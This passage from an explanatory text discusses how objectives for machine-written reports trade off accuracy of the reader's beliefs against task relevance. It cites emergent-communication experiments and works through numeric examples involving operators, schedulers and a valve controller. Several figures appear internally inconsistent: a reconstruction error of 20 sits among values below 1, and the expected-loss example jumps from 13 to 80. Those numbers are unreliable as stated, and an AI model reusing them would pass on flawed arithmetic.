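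In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues extended the method to about 25,000 photographs, where the listener had to pick one of two objects in the same picture. They also measured how closely the listener could reconstruct the speaker's internal representation of the object.

| Training objective | Correct choices | Reconstruction error |
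|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 95% | 20 |
| accurate beliefs only | 83% | 0.13 |
| low complexity only | 58% | 0.32 |
| the mixture closest to English | 72% | 0.23 |

Training on beliefs alone lowered accuracy on the task by 12 percentage points. When agents were trained on the task alone, the listener's reconstructions were far worse than those of agents trained to say as little as possible. The messages probably contained more than those reconstructions suggest, since nothing in the training encouraged the listener to reconstruct anything. The mixture in the last row gave 98% of the weight to beliefs, 1.5% to low complexity and 0.5% to the task. Gualdoni and colleagues picked it for its resemblance to English, so its lower accuracy doesn't show how well a listener would do with the best mixture.

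People also seem to use a mixture. In 2023, Sumers, Ho and colleagues observed people trading off truth against relevance in a game where a statement could be true but irrelevant to the listener's choice, or relevant but false.

The report that a mixed objective selects depends heavily on its list of goals. For the one-bit report, "idle or not" leaves 0.92 bits less log loss than "failing or not", but "failing or not" gives the operator 0.39 less regret. If the operator is the only candidate reader, the objective selects "failing or not" once the developer counts one unit of regret as more than 2.4 bits. If the reader is equally likely to be the operator or the scheduler, it selects "idle or not" however heavily the developer weights regret, because "failing or not" gives the scheduler 0.49 more regret. The objective can select "failing or not" only if the developer thinks there is more than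 a 56% chance that the reader is the operator.

This is still less demanding than specifying every reader's utilities. The belief term partly protects readers who aren't on the list, although it can favour facts that none of them needs.

### Letting the reader ask

If the reader can ask a follow-up question, the developer doesn't have to guess the goal in advance. The person who needs the position of switch 700 can ask for it and receive one more bit. Models in the GACC-Bench tests did much better when they knew the right goal, and a reader's question is a natural way to reveal it.

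A question can also let one report serve readers who want different reports. Suppose the machine sends "idle or not", and asking a question adds 0.1 to the operator's loss. After reading "not idle", the operator expects to lose 0.8 by leaving the machine running without asking, but only 0.02, plus the 0.1 for asking, after learning whether it is failing. The operator therefore asks whenever the report is "not idle", which is half the time, and loses 0.06 on average, compared with 0.40 without questions. The scheduler needs only the original report.

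The machine has to be available to answer questions and to have kept its observations. An inspector who finds the report in a file a year later may have no way to ask. The reader also has to suspect that something is missing. The hospital manager who assumes that two generators fail independently has no reason to ask about a shared fuel tank.

A misleading report can even discourage the reader from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose the operator of the cooling system can ask the controller whether the relief valve has stuck. The operator expects a definite answer, and the delay adds a loss of 3. With no report, the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the valve has stuck. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 5, and a definite answer would reduce this to 0.5, so the operator asks. If the controller answers "80%", the operator shuts the backup valve, for an expected loss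 of 13, including the 3 lost by asking.

Now suppose the operator first reads that the command to close arrived, and the probability falls to 2%. A definite answer then seems worth only 1.8, so the operator doesn't ask for one. The true statement raises the expected loss from 13 to 80.

The first report should therefore help readers see when to ask questions. For example, a single warning light could come on if any of 20 independent faults is present. If each fault has a 1% chance, the light is on 18% of the time, and the operator can then ask which fault it is. But the light provides only 0.68 bits of information on average, so an objective that scores the operator's beliefs before any questions would give a higher score to a light that shows whether some harmless fact with even odds is true, which provides 1 bit.

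Scoring beliefs after the conversation could correct this, but the simulated reader then has to choose which questions to ask, and those choices depend on its goals. A developer could instead train on questions collected from real readers. That would mean learning what those readers need, and it would work only for the kinds of readers who had a chance to ask.
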